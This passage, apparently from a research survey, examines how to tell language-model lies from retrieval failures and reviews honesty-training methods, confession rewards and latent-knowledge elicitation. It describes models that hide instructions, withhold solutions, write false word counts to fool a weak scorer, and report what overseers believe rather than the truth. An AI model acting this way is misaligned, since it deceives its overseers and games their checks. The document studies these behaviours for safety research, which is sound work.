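The researchers calculated two scores. The "deceptive intention" score compares accuracy on complete and broken chains. Let $c$ be the probability of a correct answer on a complete chain and $b$ the probability on a broken one. To cancel any general preference for "yes" or "no", the researchers also asked each question in reverse ("Is it true that the first cannot contact the last?"), which gives $c'$ and $b'$. Then

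$$\rho = \log\sqrt{\frac{c}{b}\cdot\frac{c'}{b'}}.$$

A positive score means that the model tends to treat people as connected, which the researchers call fabrication. A negative score means that it tends to miss real connections, which they call concealment. The "deceptive behaviour" score measures contradictions on broken chains:

$$\delta = \sqrt{\Pr(\text{long wrong, short right})\cdot\Pr(\text{long wrong, short right})'},$$

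where the prime again marks the reversed wording. The researchers treat the answer to the short question as the model's belief and the answer to the long one as what it chose to express.

For most models, both scores moved further from zero as the puzzles grew, though some weaker models guessed on the longest ones. The behaviour score and the size of the intention score had a rank correlation above 0.69 across models. The researchers conclude that the models were deceiving systematically rather than making simple errors.

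But anyone would expect a limited reasoner to get a hard question wrong and an easier one right. The researchers partly concede this, saying that the behaviour score alone can't separate deception from guessing on questions that are too hard, and that the intention score alone can't separate deception from a systematic hallucination. They think that high values of both are strong evidence of deception.

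Joining the scores doesn't solve the problem, as a simple model of a careless solver shows. Suppose the solver assumes that two people are connected unless it notices a gap, and that it misses a gap in a chain of $n$ people with probability $m(n)$. It always gets complete chains right and gets broken ones right with probability $1-m(n)$. If it does equally well with the reversed wording, and its errors on the long and short questions are independent, then

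$$\rho = -\ln(1-m(n)), \qquad \delta = m(n)\,\bigl(1-m(n/2)\bigr).$$

Suppose the careless solver misses 1% of gaps when the puzzle has 10 people, 10% when it has 20, and 50% when it has 40. As the puzzle grows from 20 people to 40, $\rho$ rises from 0.11 to 0.69 and $\delta$ from 0.10 to 0.45. Both scores rise together with difficulty, and $\rho$ keeps the same sign. This is the pattern that the researchers take as evidence of deception, but the solver never tries to mislead anyone.

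Several details of the results fit carelessness better. The puzzles asked for a one-word answer, which gives a model that doesn't reason first very little room to trace a chain. With ten people, GPT-4.1-mini had a behaviour score of 0.617 and GPT-4o 0.280, but o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason before answering, scored zero. (For o3-mini this is slightly flattering. It contradicted itself 10% of the time with the reversed wording, but the score multiplies that by a zero from the original wording.)

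The researchers also read the reasoning of two Qwen models and found no stated intention to deceive. In one puzzle, Qwen3-235B added a nonexistent link to a list of real ones after only 3,130 characters of reasoning. On the easier follow-up, it wrote 19,033 characters and got the answer right. The researchers suggest that it took a shortcut on the hard question. That description is fair, but taking a shortcut is closer to carelessness than to deceit.

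The smaller Qwen model's reply was more troubling because it stated that the model had checked all possible paths, although its reasoning hadn't mentioned everyone in the puzzle. The statement was false, and the evidence against it was in the conversation, but the model may still have judged its search complete.

In a further test, the researchers told GPT-4o and the small Gemma 2 9B that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed. This shifted the intention score towards finding connections but barely changed the behaviour score. If the behaviour score measured lying, giving the models a reason to agree with the user should have raised it. The researchers conclude that the behaviour score depends mainly on puzzle size. The shift in the intention score is also ambiguous, because the user's intuition gives a model both a reason to agree and some evidence that a path exists.

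### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has the clearly labelled examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. They raise three problems that apply even when an experiment has ruled out a failure of retrieval.

A false statement may be a reflex rather than a strategy. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training favoured certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It could have planned to hide the bias, or just acquired a habit of harsher wording. Changing the incentive doesn't settle this, because a reflex can respond to an incentive too. The harmful-purpose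 test has the same problem, since suspicious requests might trigger wrong answers without any plan to mislead.

Another problem is role-play. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the president that all was well. The benchmark would count that as a lie, but an author who writes a lying character isn't trying to fool the reader. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. The larger, newer models mostly rated them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher.

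The question may have made the models suspicious, so these results don't show that they saw the scenario as fiction while they were answering. The theatrical reply is better evidence, because it came before anyone asked. Role-play is less of an excuse when the output could reach a real audience. A model that drafts a false press release has produced a usable falsehood even if it treated the task as an exercise.

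A prompt can change what the model believes, and this is the problem that most directly affects comparisons between pressured and neutral answers. It seemed to happen when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen. After a MASK prompt, the sentence "You can stop roleplaying now" nearly always brought Gemini back to its own identity. It didn't when the prompt had simply stated that the model was Qwen, and then only long questioning with convincing evidence, or prompts resembling attempts to break its safeguards, changed the answer. Gemini dropped the role easily if the original prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" or named an obviously fictional character.

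They reject the idea that Gemini was just obeying its instructions, because "pretend" is an instruction too and didn't have the same effect. That argument isn't conclusive, because companies often give a model a new name in their own products, and a model could learn to keep an assigned name without believing it. A test with practical consequences would help, such as having a model that says it is Qwen choose between settings that work only for Gemini and settings that work only for Qwen. Its choice would show which identity it uses when acting.

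Ren and colleagues tried to avoid changing the model's beliefs by leaving out prompts that claim to offer new evidence. This should help with well-known facts, since telling a model that it works for a campaign gives it no reason to change its beliefs about what a president did. It helps less when the prompt describes the model itself or an invented situation.

Smith and colleagues think that looking for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent brings back versions of all three difficulties, including the doubt about what the model believes. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may know that the answer is false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. In role-play, it isn't clear whether a fictional statement counts as false. These are persuasive reasons to doubt labels of known falsehood, but labelling deception also requires judging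 intent, which is uncertain too. For example, Gemma fairly clearly stated a known falsehood when it gave a wrong letter and then confessed, but this is a poor example of deception.

Labels can also miss lies. In another MASK example, a church's assistant admitted that the staff knew about rodents, but made up the claim that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. The benchmark covers only whether the staff knew, so it recorded no lie. Smith and colleagues found little agreement between such labels and the judgments of a model that assessed whole conversations. They accept that this disagreement matters less for comparing models' overall rates of lying than for deciding whether a particular statement was a lie.

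### Observations that would favour each verdict

Several changes to an experiment would help distinguish a lie from a retrieval failure, though no single comparison is enough. The table assumes that the experimenter has found a false claim that the model rejects in a fresh, neutral conversation.

| Change | If the model is lying | If retrieval has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question without a reason to mislead | It gives the true answer | It makes the same error |
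| Reward the true answer | It gives the true answer | It still can't, though it may hedge |
| Keep the reason to mislead but ask for a verdict | It often defends the claim | It usually rejects the claim |
| Put the fact in the prompt | It goes on stating the falsehood while that pays | It gives the true answer |
| Tell it that the listener can check | It may stop, to avoid being caught | Its answer hardly changes |
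| Let it reason first, and read the reasoning | It may state the truth and then plan to say something else | It finds the answer, or shows that it can't |

A plan to deceive in a model's written reasoning is strong evidence that the model lied. The absence of such a plan is only weak evidence that it didn't, since a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Smith and colleagues warn that researchers who label examples only by the stated reasoning will count every lie it doesn't reveal as honest.

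Other explanations for a false statement can be tested in other ways. If the model reasoned carelessly, giving it more time to think should remove the error even if its incentives stay the same. If the statement is a reflex, the model will tend to repeat it even after it stops working. If the model is playing a role, it should drop the claim when someone ends the role-play. If the prompt has changed the model's belief, the model should keep using the false claim in private calculations and in decisions where it is penalized for being wrong.

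The Suez answer meets one of the conditions for a retrieval failure, because the model gave the wrong date when it had no apparent reason to mislead. The most useful next step would be to offer the model a reward for the right date and ask the open question again. If it then answered 1869, a retrieval failure would be a very unlikely explanation for the first answer, and the experimenter would have to look for a reason to mislead in a question that had seemed neutral.

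## What should honesty training reward?

Developers train a model partly by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, so to train honesty they have to decide which outputs count as dishonest. Suppose a model answers that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 and then judges that date false. If the answer was a lie, training should penalise it, because the model had the right date available and withheld it. If the model failed to retrieve the right date, 1869, penalising the contradiction between its answer and its later judgement doesn't help it find that date. The model could avoid the penalty by hedging or declining to answer, which would help its users, or by learning to accept 1859, which would only hide the mistake.

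When nothing in the question rewards a false answer, statements that a model would itself judge false look more like retrieval failures, guesses not marked as guesses, or hasty answers than like lies. If that is right, training should teach the model to check its answers and to hedge or abstain when it is unsure. It should penalize false statements as lies only when the model has an incentive to make them.

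### Two ways to end a contradiction

In the invented example of 100 answers, the model rejected 22 of its own claims, 18 of them wrong and 4 right. If the developer now rewards agreement between answers and verdicts until they always match, the model could achieve this by withdrawing the answers it rejects or by accepting everything it says.

| | Before training | Withdraws what it rejects | Accepts everything it says |
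|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 70 | 66 | 70 |
| Wrong answers given | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| Questions left unanswered | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Wrong answers that a verdict would expose | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement, for the answers given | 78% | 100% | 100% |

A reward only for agreement between a model's answers and its verdicts doesn't distinguish between a model that withdraws the answers it rejects and one that accepts everything. The first model loses 4 right answers, but its error rate falls from 30% to 15%. The second gives its users the same 30 false answers, and asking it to check them no longer exposes any. Its accuracy as a verifier falls from 84% to 70%. If we took the verdict as the model's belief, we would have to say that the second model had become perfectly honest, although none of its answers had changed.

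Accepting everything is probably also easier to learn, because the model only has to replace "no" with "yes". To correct a wrong answer, it has to find the right one, and Gemma 3 27B did that for only about a third of the wrong trivia answers it rejected.

### Training on answers and verdicts that agree

Li and colleagues proposed an early method, consistency fine-tuning, in 2023. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Their method has four steps:

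1. The model answers a set of questions and gives a verdict on each answer.
2. The researchers discard every pair in which the answer and the verdict disagree.
3. They train the original model to make the remaining answers and verdicts more probable.
4. The trained model produces a new set of pairs, and the process repeats.

Over the pairs that survive the second step, training maximises the average of

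$$\ln P_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{open question}) + \ln P_\theta(\text{verdict} \mid \text{claim shown}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The first term changes the model as a generator and the second changes it as a verifier, so either can move towards the other. The method needs no answer key.

Training on accepted answers can still improve accuracy, because answers the model approves are more likely to be right. In the invented example, 66 of the 78 accepted answers are right (85%), compared with 70% of all the answers. But the 12 wrong answers also become training examples, each with a verdict approving it, so the model becomes more likely to repeat both the mistake and the approval.

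The researchers kept the precautions from their consistency measurements, so a verifier that always output "yes" wouldn't pass the filter. But those precautions don't stop a verifier from learning to approve whatever the generator gives as its best answer.

Over three rounds, Alpaca-30B's average agreement across six tasks rose from 65.1% to 94.1%, but the quality of its answers improved much less evenly. The table shows four of the tasks. The last two columns give the generator's accuracy, except on the persona task, where GPT-4 graded the answers.

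| Task | Agreement before | Agreement after | Answer score before | Answer score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 62.9% | 96.5% | 66.8% | 72.7% |
| Equation puzzle | 71.2% | 97.0% | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Writing as a persona | 49.0% | 98.0% | 41.8% | 83.7% |
| Trivia | 79.9% | 96.4% | 66.3% | 67.5% |

On the persona task, the model became more consistent and performed much better. On trivia, disagreement fell from about 20% to under 4%, but accuracy rose by only 1.2 percentage points. Training on all the pairs raised trivia accuracy slightly more, to 68.4%. On the equation puzzle, agreement rose between the first and third rounds while the generator's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 47.5%.

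Li and colleagues think the result depends on how evenly matched the two roles are. If one is much stronger, the pairs that agree mostly reflect its judgement, and only the weaker role learns from them. Whatever the cause, someone who measured honesty by counting contradictions on trivia would have seen a large gain, although users would have received almost as many false answers as before.

### Training the verdict to follow the answer

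RankAlign, the method that Rodriguez and colleagues proposed in 2025, explicitly moves the verifier towards the generator. It starts with two question-and-answer pairs to which the generator gives clearly different probabilities. Let $x_w$ be the verifier query for the more probable answer and $x_l$ the query for the less probable one. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Bigl(\beta\bigl[\log p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid x_w) - \log p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid x_l)\bigr]\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

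where $\beta$ controls how sensitive the loss is to the difference. The loss is small when the verifier is readier to say "yes" to the answer that the generator prefers.

With $\beta = 1$, the loss simplifies to $-\ln\frac{a}{a+b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of "yes" for the preferred answer and the other answer. Suppose a model answering the question about the canal gives 1859 a probability of 0.6 and 1869 a probability of 0.1. As a verifier, it assigns "yes" a probability of 0.2 for 1859 and 0.7 for 1869. The loss is $-\ln(0.2/0.9) \approx 1.50$. Swapping the verifier's two probabilities would lower the loss to about 0.25, so training pushes the model to accept the wrong date and reject the right one.

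The researchers also tested the reverse method, which trains the generator to follow the verifier's ranking and would make 1869 a more likely answer. The main method raised the correlation between the two sets of scores by an average of 31.8 points on a 100-point scale, and the reverse method raised it much less. They suggest that the generator's probabilities may be better calibrated than the verifier's, since the ability to judge answers comes largely from later training.

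Correlation can rise while the generator and the verifier both get worse. On trivia questions, the main method raised the correlation for Gemma-2-2B from 19.4 to 56.8. But the verifier then accepted 39.8% of right answers, down from 63.7%. The generator's score for ranking the right answer highly fell from 52.8 to 9.6, where 100 would mean the right answer always came first. The generator changed even though the loss covers only verdicts, because both roles use the same weights. The reverse method also lowered the generator's score, to 17.0. The damage was smaller elsewhere. On the same questions, generator scores for two Llama models hardly changed.

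Rodriguez and colleagues write that whether to train the generator to match the verifier or the reverse may depend on which role is more accurate. For half-learned facts such as old basketball scores, the verifier is usually more accurate, so a developer who wanted fewer falsehoods would not want to train it to match the generator.

### Consistent models and clinical mistakes

Evidence from newer models also suggests that agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy. Mancoridis and Hitzig built 12 tests and ran them on ten models, using 491 concepts. In each test, a model is asked to produce something with a stated property and then judges whether it has that property. In one, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers it.

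They then compared consistency with performance on realistic medical cases, each paired with a mistake that physicians had confirmed. For each model and medical concept, they measured how often the model repeated the known mistakes ($Y$), its accuracy on medical exam questions ($A$) and its consistency after correcting for chance ($C$). They fitted the formula

$$\text{logit}\,\mathbb{E}[Y] = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 C$$

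and estimated $\beta_2$ at 1.116. Between two models with equal exam accuracy, a difference of 0.2 in consistency would therefore go with about 25% higher odds of repeating a known mistake ($e^{0.22} \approx 1.25$).

This estimate depends on comparing ten models, four of them from OpenAI. After accounting for the similarity of results from the same model, the evidence for the link is only moderately strong ($p = 0.036$). The link disappears within a single model, which doesn't make significantly more of the known mistakes on the concepts it applies more consistently ($\beta_2 = 0.147$, $p = 0.66$).

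A general readiness to say "yes" might explain the result. A lenient model approves its own work, which makes it look consistent, and may also approve medical advice that leaves out a warning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they didn't fully separate this tendency from consistency. The link also weakened substantially when they removed one test, which checks whether a model will write and then endorse an answer with incomplete reasoning. In their clinical data, models commonly made a similar mistake, giving broadly sensible advice but omitting the signs that a patient needs urgent care.

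This study gives developers a reason not to treat agreement as a sign of reliability, and to check whether a model that has become more consistent has also become more lenient. It doesn't show that training a model to be more consistent causes mistakes, because nobody in the study did such training.

### Rewards for declining to answer

Training can discourage false answers without deciding what the model believes. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared a model's answers with known correct ones and gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same question several times and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes a relative score,

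$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with positive relative scores more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. Suppose the model answers a question twice, once wrongly and once with "I don't know". If only right answers count, both replies earn −1, so neither beats the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. With the three-way reward, "I don't know" gets a relative score of +1 and the wrong answer gets −1. If one reply is right and the other is "I don't know", the right answer gets the higher score.

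Like the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, this reward scheme makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold, here 50%. If "I don't know" earned $a$ points instead of 0, the threshold would be $(1+a)/2$, so a reward of 0.5 would make the model answer only when it was at least 75% sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for abstention gives direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

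The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of questions that the model answered without reference material.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The model gave almost as many right answers as before and far fewer wrong ones. Qwen2.5 7B lost more right answers, which fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. Rewarding only right answers produced more right answers from Llama but taught it never to decline, so it also gave more wrong ones.

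Adding a point for a right answer and subtracting one for a wrong answer rewards truthfulness rather than honesty, because the score doesn't depend on whether the model would judge its answer true. This is a good way to discourage guesses, since a developer can train the model to stop saying 1859 without first working out whether it was lying. But someone has to know the right answers, and the method teaches a model to be honest about questions nobody can check only if the training generalizes to them.

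Wei and colleagues also describe a variant that gives "I don't know" a full point when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. They test for this by sampling 256 answers and checking whether any is right. But Gemma 2 9B never gave the correct answer, Volvo Buses, in 1,000 attempts, although a probe on its activations ranked that answer first. So the test can show that a model can't produce a fact, but the model may still have it stored. When a model fails to retrieve a stored fact, "I don't know" is better than a wrong date but worse than an answer it could have found by checking.

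### Training a model to check

*Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes a set of Arabic-language AI systems, includes a method for training a model to check its answer before giving it. The model learns to draft an answer, ask and answer a verification question about it, revise the draft if necessary, judge whether the results agree, and then answer or abstain. This method suits retrieval failures, because the verification question might bring out 1869 before the user sees 1859.

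Such examples have to include some wrong initial answers, or the model would never practise catching one. The researchers leave these answers in the text but exclude them from the training objective, so that the model learns from the checks that follow without learning to produce the errors. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) also excludes hallucinated steps from the objective. It reports that the model hallucinates substantially less and still answers most of the questions it answered before, and it presents the method as an alternative to training that relies on refusals.

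A check's usefulness depends on how good the verifier is, and developers can train the verifier too. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains a model to judge its own solutions by rewarding verdicts that match a reference label. The model therefore gets no reward for agreeing with a wrong answer.

Using the model's own verdicts to reward its answers would be riskier. In the invented example, the 12 wrong answers that the model accepts would get the same reward as right ones, and the 4 right answers that it rejects would lose points. If training also changed the verifier, the model could get the maximum reward by accepting everything. To prevent this, a developer would need to keep the verifier fixed or keep training it against known answers. Even a fixed verifier would still reward the mistakes it tends to miss.

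### Honest answers under pressure

Teaching a model to check won't stop it from lying when it already has the right answer. To address that problem, Wang and colleagues tested honesty fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of honest replies to prompts that encourage deception. In half of the examples, the model has a hidden instruction to deceive users and discloses it when asked. In the other half, the model has already misled a user, for instance by calling a grinding brake normal, and admits it when questioned.

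The researchers tested the training on five kinds of dishonesty, without using any correct answers from those tests. The average rate of honest responses rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when they also prompted the model to be honest. Fine-tuning on unrelated material such as computer code and web pages helped less, so disrupting a fragile habit of lying doesn't explain the whole gain.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models must already have had the relevant facts, because this training didn't contain them. But that would also be true if the training had improved retrieval, so the argument doesn't show that the models were lying less.

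The individual tests help separate these explanations. One test used questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered wrongly only when a user seemed to intend harm. The model could retrieve the right answers to these questions, so a higher honesty rate means that the user's apparent intent caused fewer wrong answers. With fine-tuning and prompting together, the rate on this test reached about 80% or more.

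Researchers had trained another model to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them. After the same combination of training and prompting, it could describe an instruction to treat every moment as high drama. It had always been able to use that instruction when writing, so the later training probably removed the denial rather than improving the model's access to information.

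The password-locked model is less clear. It may have stopped withholding good solutions, or it may have started to work more carefully.

None of these tests covers a claim like the Suez answer. Researchers could test how honesty training affects such claims by collecting neutral questions where a model gives a wrong answer and then rejects it, and asking them again after the training. If the training only reduces lying, most retrieval failures should remain. If it improves retrieval, some answers should become right, and if it teaches caution, the model should hedge more often. Greater caution is plausible because the instructions for generating the honest examples told the model to admit when it was unsure.

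Training that targets incentives also has a loophole. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its statement under pressure differs from its answer to a neutral question. The model could avoid the penalty by telling the truth both times, but also by giving the false answer both times. The developer can close this loophole only by including enough questions with known answers, and must then hope that the honesty carries over to questions whose answers aren't known.

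The effect of honesty training also depends on how a lie is defined. Wang and colleagues found that most of their lie detectors flagged about 5% of a model's replies to ordinary requests, and that some of the flagged replies contained genuine inaccuracies. They consider this rate plausibly close to the true rate of dishonesty, because their definition includes mistakes that the model can recognise. They say such detectors might be used in training, but they didn't study this. A developer who used them that way would penalise retrieval failures as well as lies, and might teach the model to judge its mistakes to be correct.

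### A separate reward for confession

Another approach rewards the model for reporting honestly on its answer afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" on request after it has answered. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task therefore keeps any reward it got for the answer and gets more for admitting that it cheated.

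*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might learn to confess even when it could fool the scorer. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance. The trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also have a 50% chance of success, but an honest admission is more likely to convince the scorer because the model can easily show how the trick works. Honesty therefore earns more reward in the confession, even though the scorer is no better than the one the trick fooled.

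An experiment with a deliberately weak scorer supports this reasoning. The task required sentences of alternating lengths, and the scorer was bad at counting words. The model learned to write false word counts after its sentences, and the scorer accepted them. The same scorer also graded the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

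On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of misbehaviour left unreported would be higher. If the model had misbehaved half the time, for example, it would have left about 9% of its misbehaviour unreported. Training didn't help on every test. Barak and colleagues found fewer full admissions when a model had deliberately answered badly to avoid a stated limit on its score, although in most of the replies that fell short, the model admitted the wrong answers but didn't give the reason.

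Confession training rewards a report such as "I gave 1859, but that date is wrong" for its honesty, whereas consistency fine-tuning would discard it because it contradicts the answer. A developer who used both methods on the same answers would train the model both to report its errors and to stop detecting them. The confession doesn't correct the answer, so users benefit only if someone shows them the report or acts on it.

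If a model didn't know that it had made an error, asking it to confess can help only if it finds the error when it reviews its answer. The request prompts this review, much as a verification question does, so it may reveal an error caused by a retrieval failure. Admitting such an error isn't evidence that the model knew the answer was false when it gave it. If the model still can't recognise the error, it will report in good faith that the answer was correct. OpenAI found that almost all failures to confess happened when the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't realised that it had made a mistake.

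The scorer may not catch such a report either. It has no known correct answers to check against and judges only whether the account is complete and well supported, so an honest but mistaken report can score well. The section on uncertainties helps somewhat, because a model that can't say whether 1859 is wrong may still be able to say that it was unsure. In the invented example, even a confession that perfectly matched the model's verdicts would flag 22 answers, 4 of them needlessly, and miss the 12 wrong answers that the model accepts, which someone would need a source other than the model to find.

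## Can asking a model to check claims bring out what it knows but does not say?

AI researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model has and uses in its work but doesn't report when asked. If the Suez model has stored 1869 but answers 1859, the right date is latent knowledge, and a verification question partly brings it out by getting the model to reject the wrong one. Developers hope to do the same for things they can't look up, such as whether code a model wrote contains a flaw that the model hasn't mentioned. Whether a verification question can help with that depends on why the model gave a false answer.

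### The guarded vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos they judge to be good.

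Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake could produce a perfect video. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have taken the swap into account, so it has the information that the diamond is gone. But it outputs only a video in which the diamond seems to be there.

The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough that people can be sure of the answer. Two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. A "direct translator" turns the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two disagree only when a plan fools the people watching, and the training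 contains no such cases. If the people labeling the training cases make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it makes the same mistake.

Better labels help only partly. One person could operate the vault, try to fool another, and then label the video using inside knowledge. This would expose a reporter that repeats what the onlooker believes, but not one that says what the best-informed person could work out from the video. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another way to recognise a human simulator, using its activations. If those activations help another model predict what people will believe, the reporter is probably simulating people.

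Christiano and colleagues count a case against a training method only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows that it is wrong. Their evidence that the model knows is that its predictor correctly predicts the effects of an event that its reporter denies. They don't rely on asking the model to check its answer, and doing so wouldn't help in this example. The question about the diamond is already a yes-or-no question, and a human simulator that wrongly said the diamond was there would also accept that claim when asked to check it. A search for claims the model itself rejects would therefore find nothing.

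### Why the cause matters

A verification question gives a model a second chance to use a fact it couldn't retrieve when asked an open question, and the model has no reason to withhold it. But a model with a reason to mislead has the same reason to give a false verdict. In the invented brochure experiment, the lying model accepted 1859 under pressure almost as often as it stated it, so asking for a verdict there would reveal almost nothing.

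Without the pressure, the lying model seldom accepted 1859 as correct, but it seldom stated it either. Removing the pressure was therefore enough to expose the lie, and the experimenter didn't need to ask the model to judge the date. Changing the situation won't work if the motive for lying comes from the topic instead. A model that wants to hide a goal has a reason to lie about it whenever the goal comes up.

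| Why the model states a falsehood | Verdict in the same situation | Verdict in a neutral situation |
|---|---|---|
| It can't retrieve the fact | Usually helps | Usually helps |
| The situation gives it a reason to mislead | Usually repeats the lie | Usually helps, but so does asking the open question again |
| It has a reason to hide the subject itself | Usually repeats the lie | Helps only if the model fails to keep its story consistent |
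| Training taught it to say what people believe | Repeats the falsehood | Repeats the falsehood |

Asking a model to check its claims therefore works best on honest mistakes. Even if a model catches many of its own factual errors, its developer has little evidence about whether it would admit to a lie.

### Spotting a flaw and explaining it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) looked for latent knowledge by comparing how well models write answers, judge them and criticise them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, to judge whether a summary had a flaw, and to write a criticism pointing the flaw out. Because each model learned all these tasks, they expected a model that "knew about" a mistake in one role to know about it in the others.

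To compare the tasks on one scale, they had a model write two answers to each question and measured the quality of the answer that each method would pick:

- **generation:** an answer picked at random;
- **discrimination:** the answer that the model judged less likely to contain a flaw;
- **critique:** the answer that came off better after the model had criticised both, with people deciding whether each criticism was valid and how serious it was.

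In the invented example of 100 answers, the generator is right 70% of the time. Suppose it answers each question twice, independently, and the experimenter picks the answer the verifier accepts, or picks at random if the verifier accepts both or rejects both. If the error rates are the same for every question, accuracy rises to about 81%, so the gap between generation and discrimination is 11 percentage points. With a perfect verifier, accuracy would be 91%.

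In the experiments, discrimination beat generation on every task the models could do at all. On the summaries and a logic puzzle, discrimination also beat critique, so the models could pick the better answer more reliably than they could show a person what was wrong with the worse one. On six-digit sums and a reading test, critique beat discrimination. For the summaries, the gap between discrimination and critique was about the same in larger and smaller models. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express as criticism.

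The paper also mentions a less interesting explanation. A model might have learned that a certain writing style often goes with flawed summaries, and rated a summary lower for its style. That would help it choose between answers, but it would not have detected a specific flaw that it was leaving unsaid.

The models in that study are now very old. In *UQ*, the 2025 benchmark of unsolved questions, OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of extremely hard exam questions correctly, but was 65% accurate when judging other models' answers. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the answers o3 judged were wrong. In the benchmark's main comparison of checking methods, the published rates imply that only about 65 of 500 answers were right. A judge that rejected every answer would have been 87% accurate, better than any method in that comparison.

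When the researchers simply asked o3 whether an answer was correct, it accepted 78% of the right answers and, by the same arithmetic, about 45% of the wrong ones. In the most precise method, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both checked each answer in several stages, and an answer had to pass every check. This method accepted only about 6% of the wrong answers, but also only 25% of the right ones.

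The researchers then used similar checks on questions with no known answer. Answers to 144 questions passed. People reviewed 91 of these and found 10 correct. Models often cited references that don't exist, and the checks didn't catch this. So even after a strict series of checks, people still had to do most of the work of finding the correct answers.

### Looking for verdicts in activations

If a model might lie in its verdicts, researchers could try to find the verdict inside the model instead of asking for it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) takes this approach to the Alignment Research Center's problem, on the assumption that an AI is knowledgeable but its behaviour can't be trusted. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced.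 It has four steps:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$).
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. From each "Yes" version, subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word.
4. Train a probe $p$ to give each version a probability of being true.

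Training minimises a two-term loss, averaged over all the questions, that is small when the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0. Levinstein and Herrmann used the same loss in their later test of the method. Training uses no labels for which version is true, so in principle the method could work on questions that people can't answer. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave higher accuracy.

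The study covered six models and ten sets of questions. One model had trained on most of the questions. Across the other five, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for probes trained on labelled answers. On GPT-J, the only model in the study with the same basic design as most current chatbots, the method was right 61.7% of the time.

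Burns and colleagues also put a list of wrongly answered questions before the real one to try to get the model to copy the pattern. The list had little effect on most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. This suggests that UnifiedQA still had knowledge that its answers did not reflect. But the models behaved similarly when the listed answers were correct, so the list may have disrupted UnifiedQA's answers without leading it to copy the errors.

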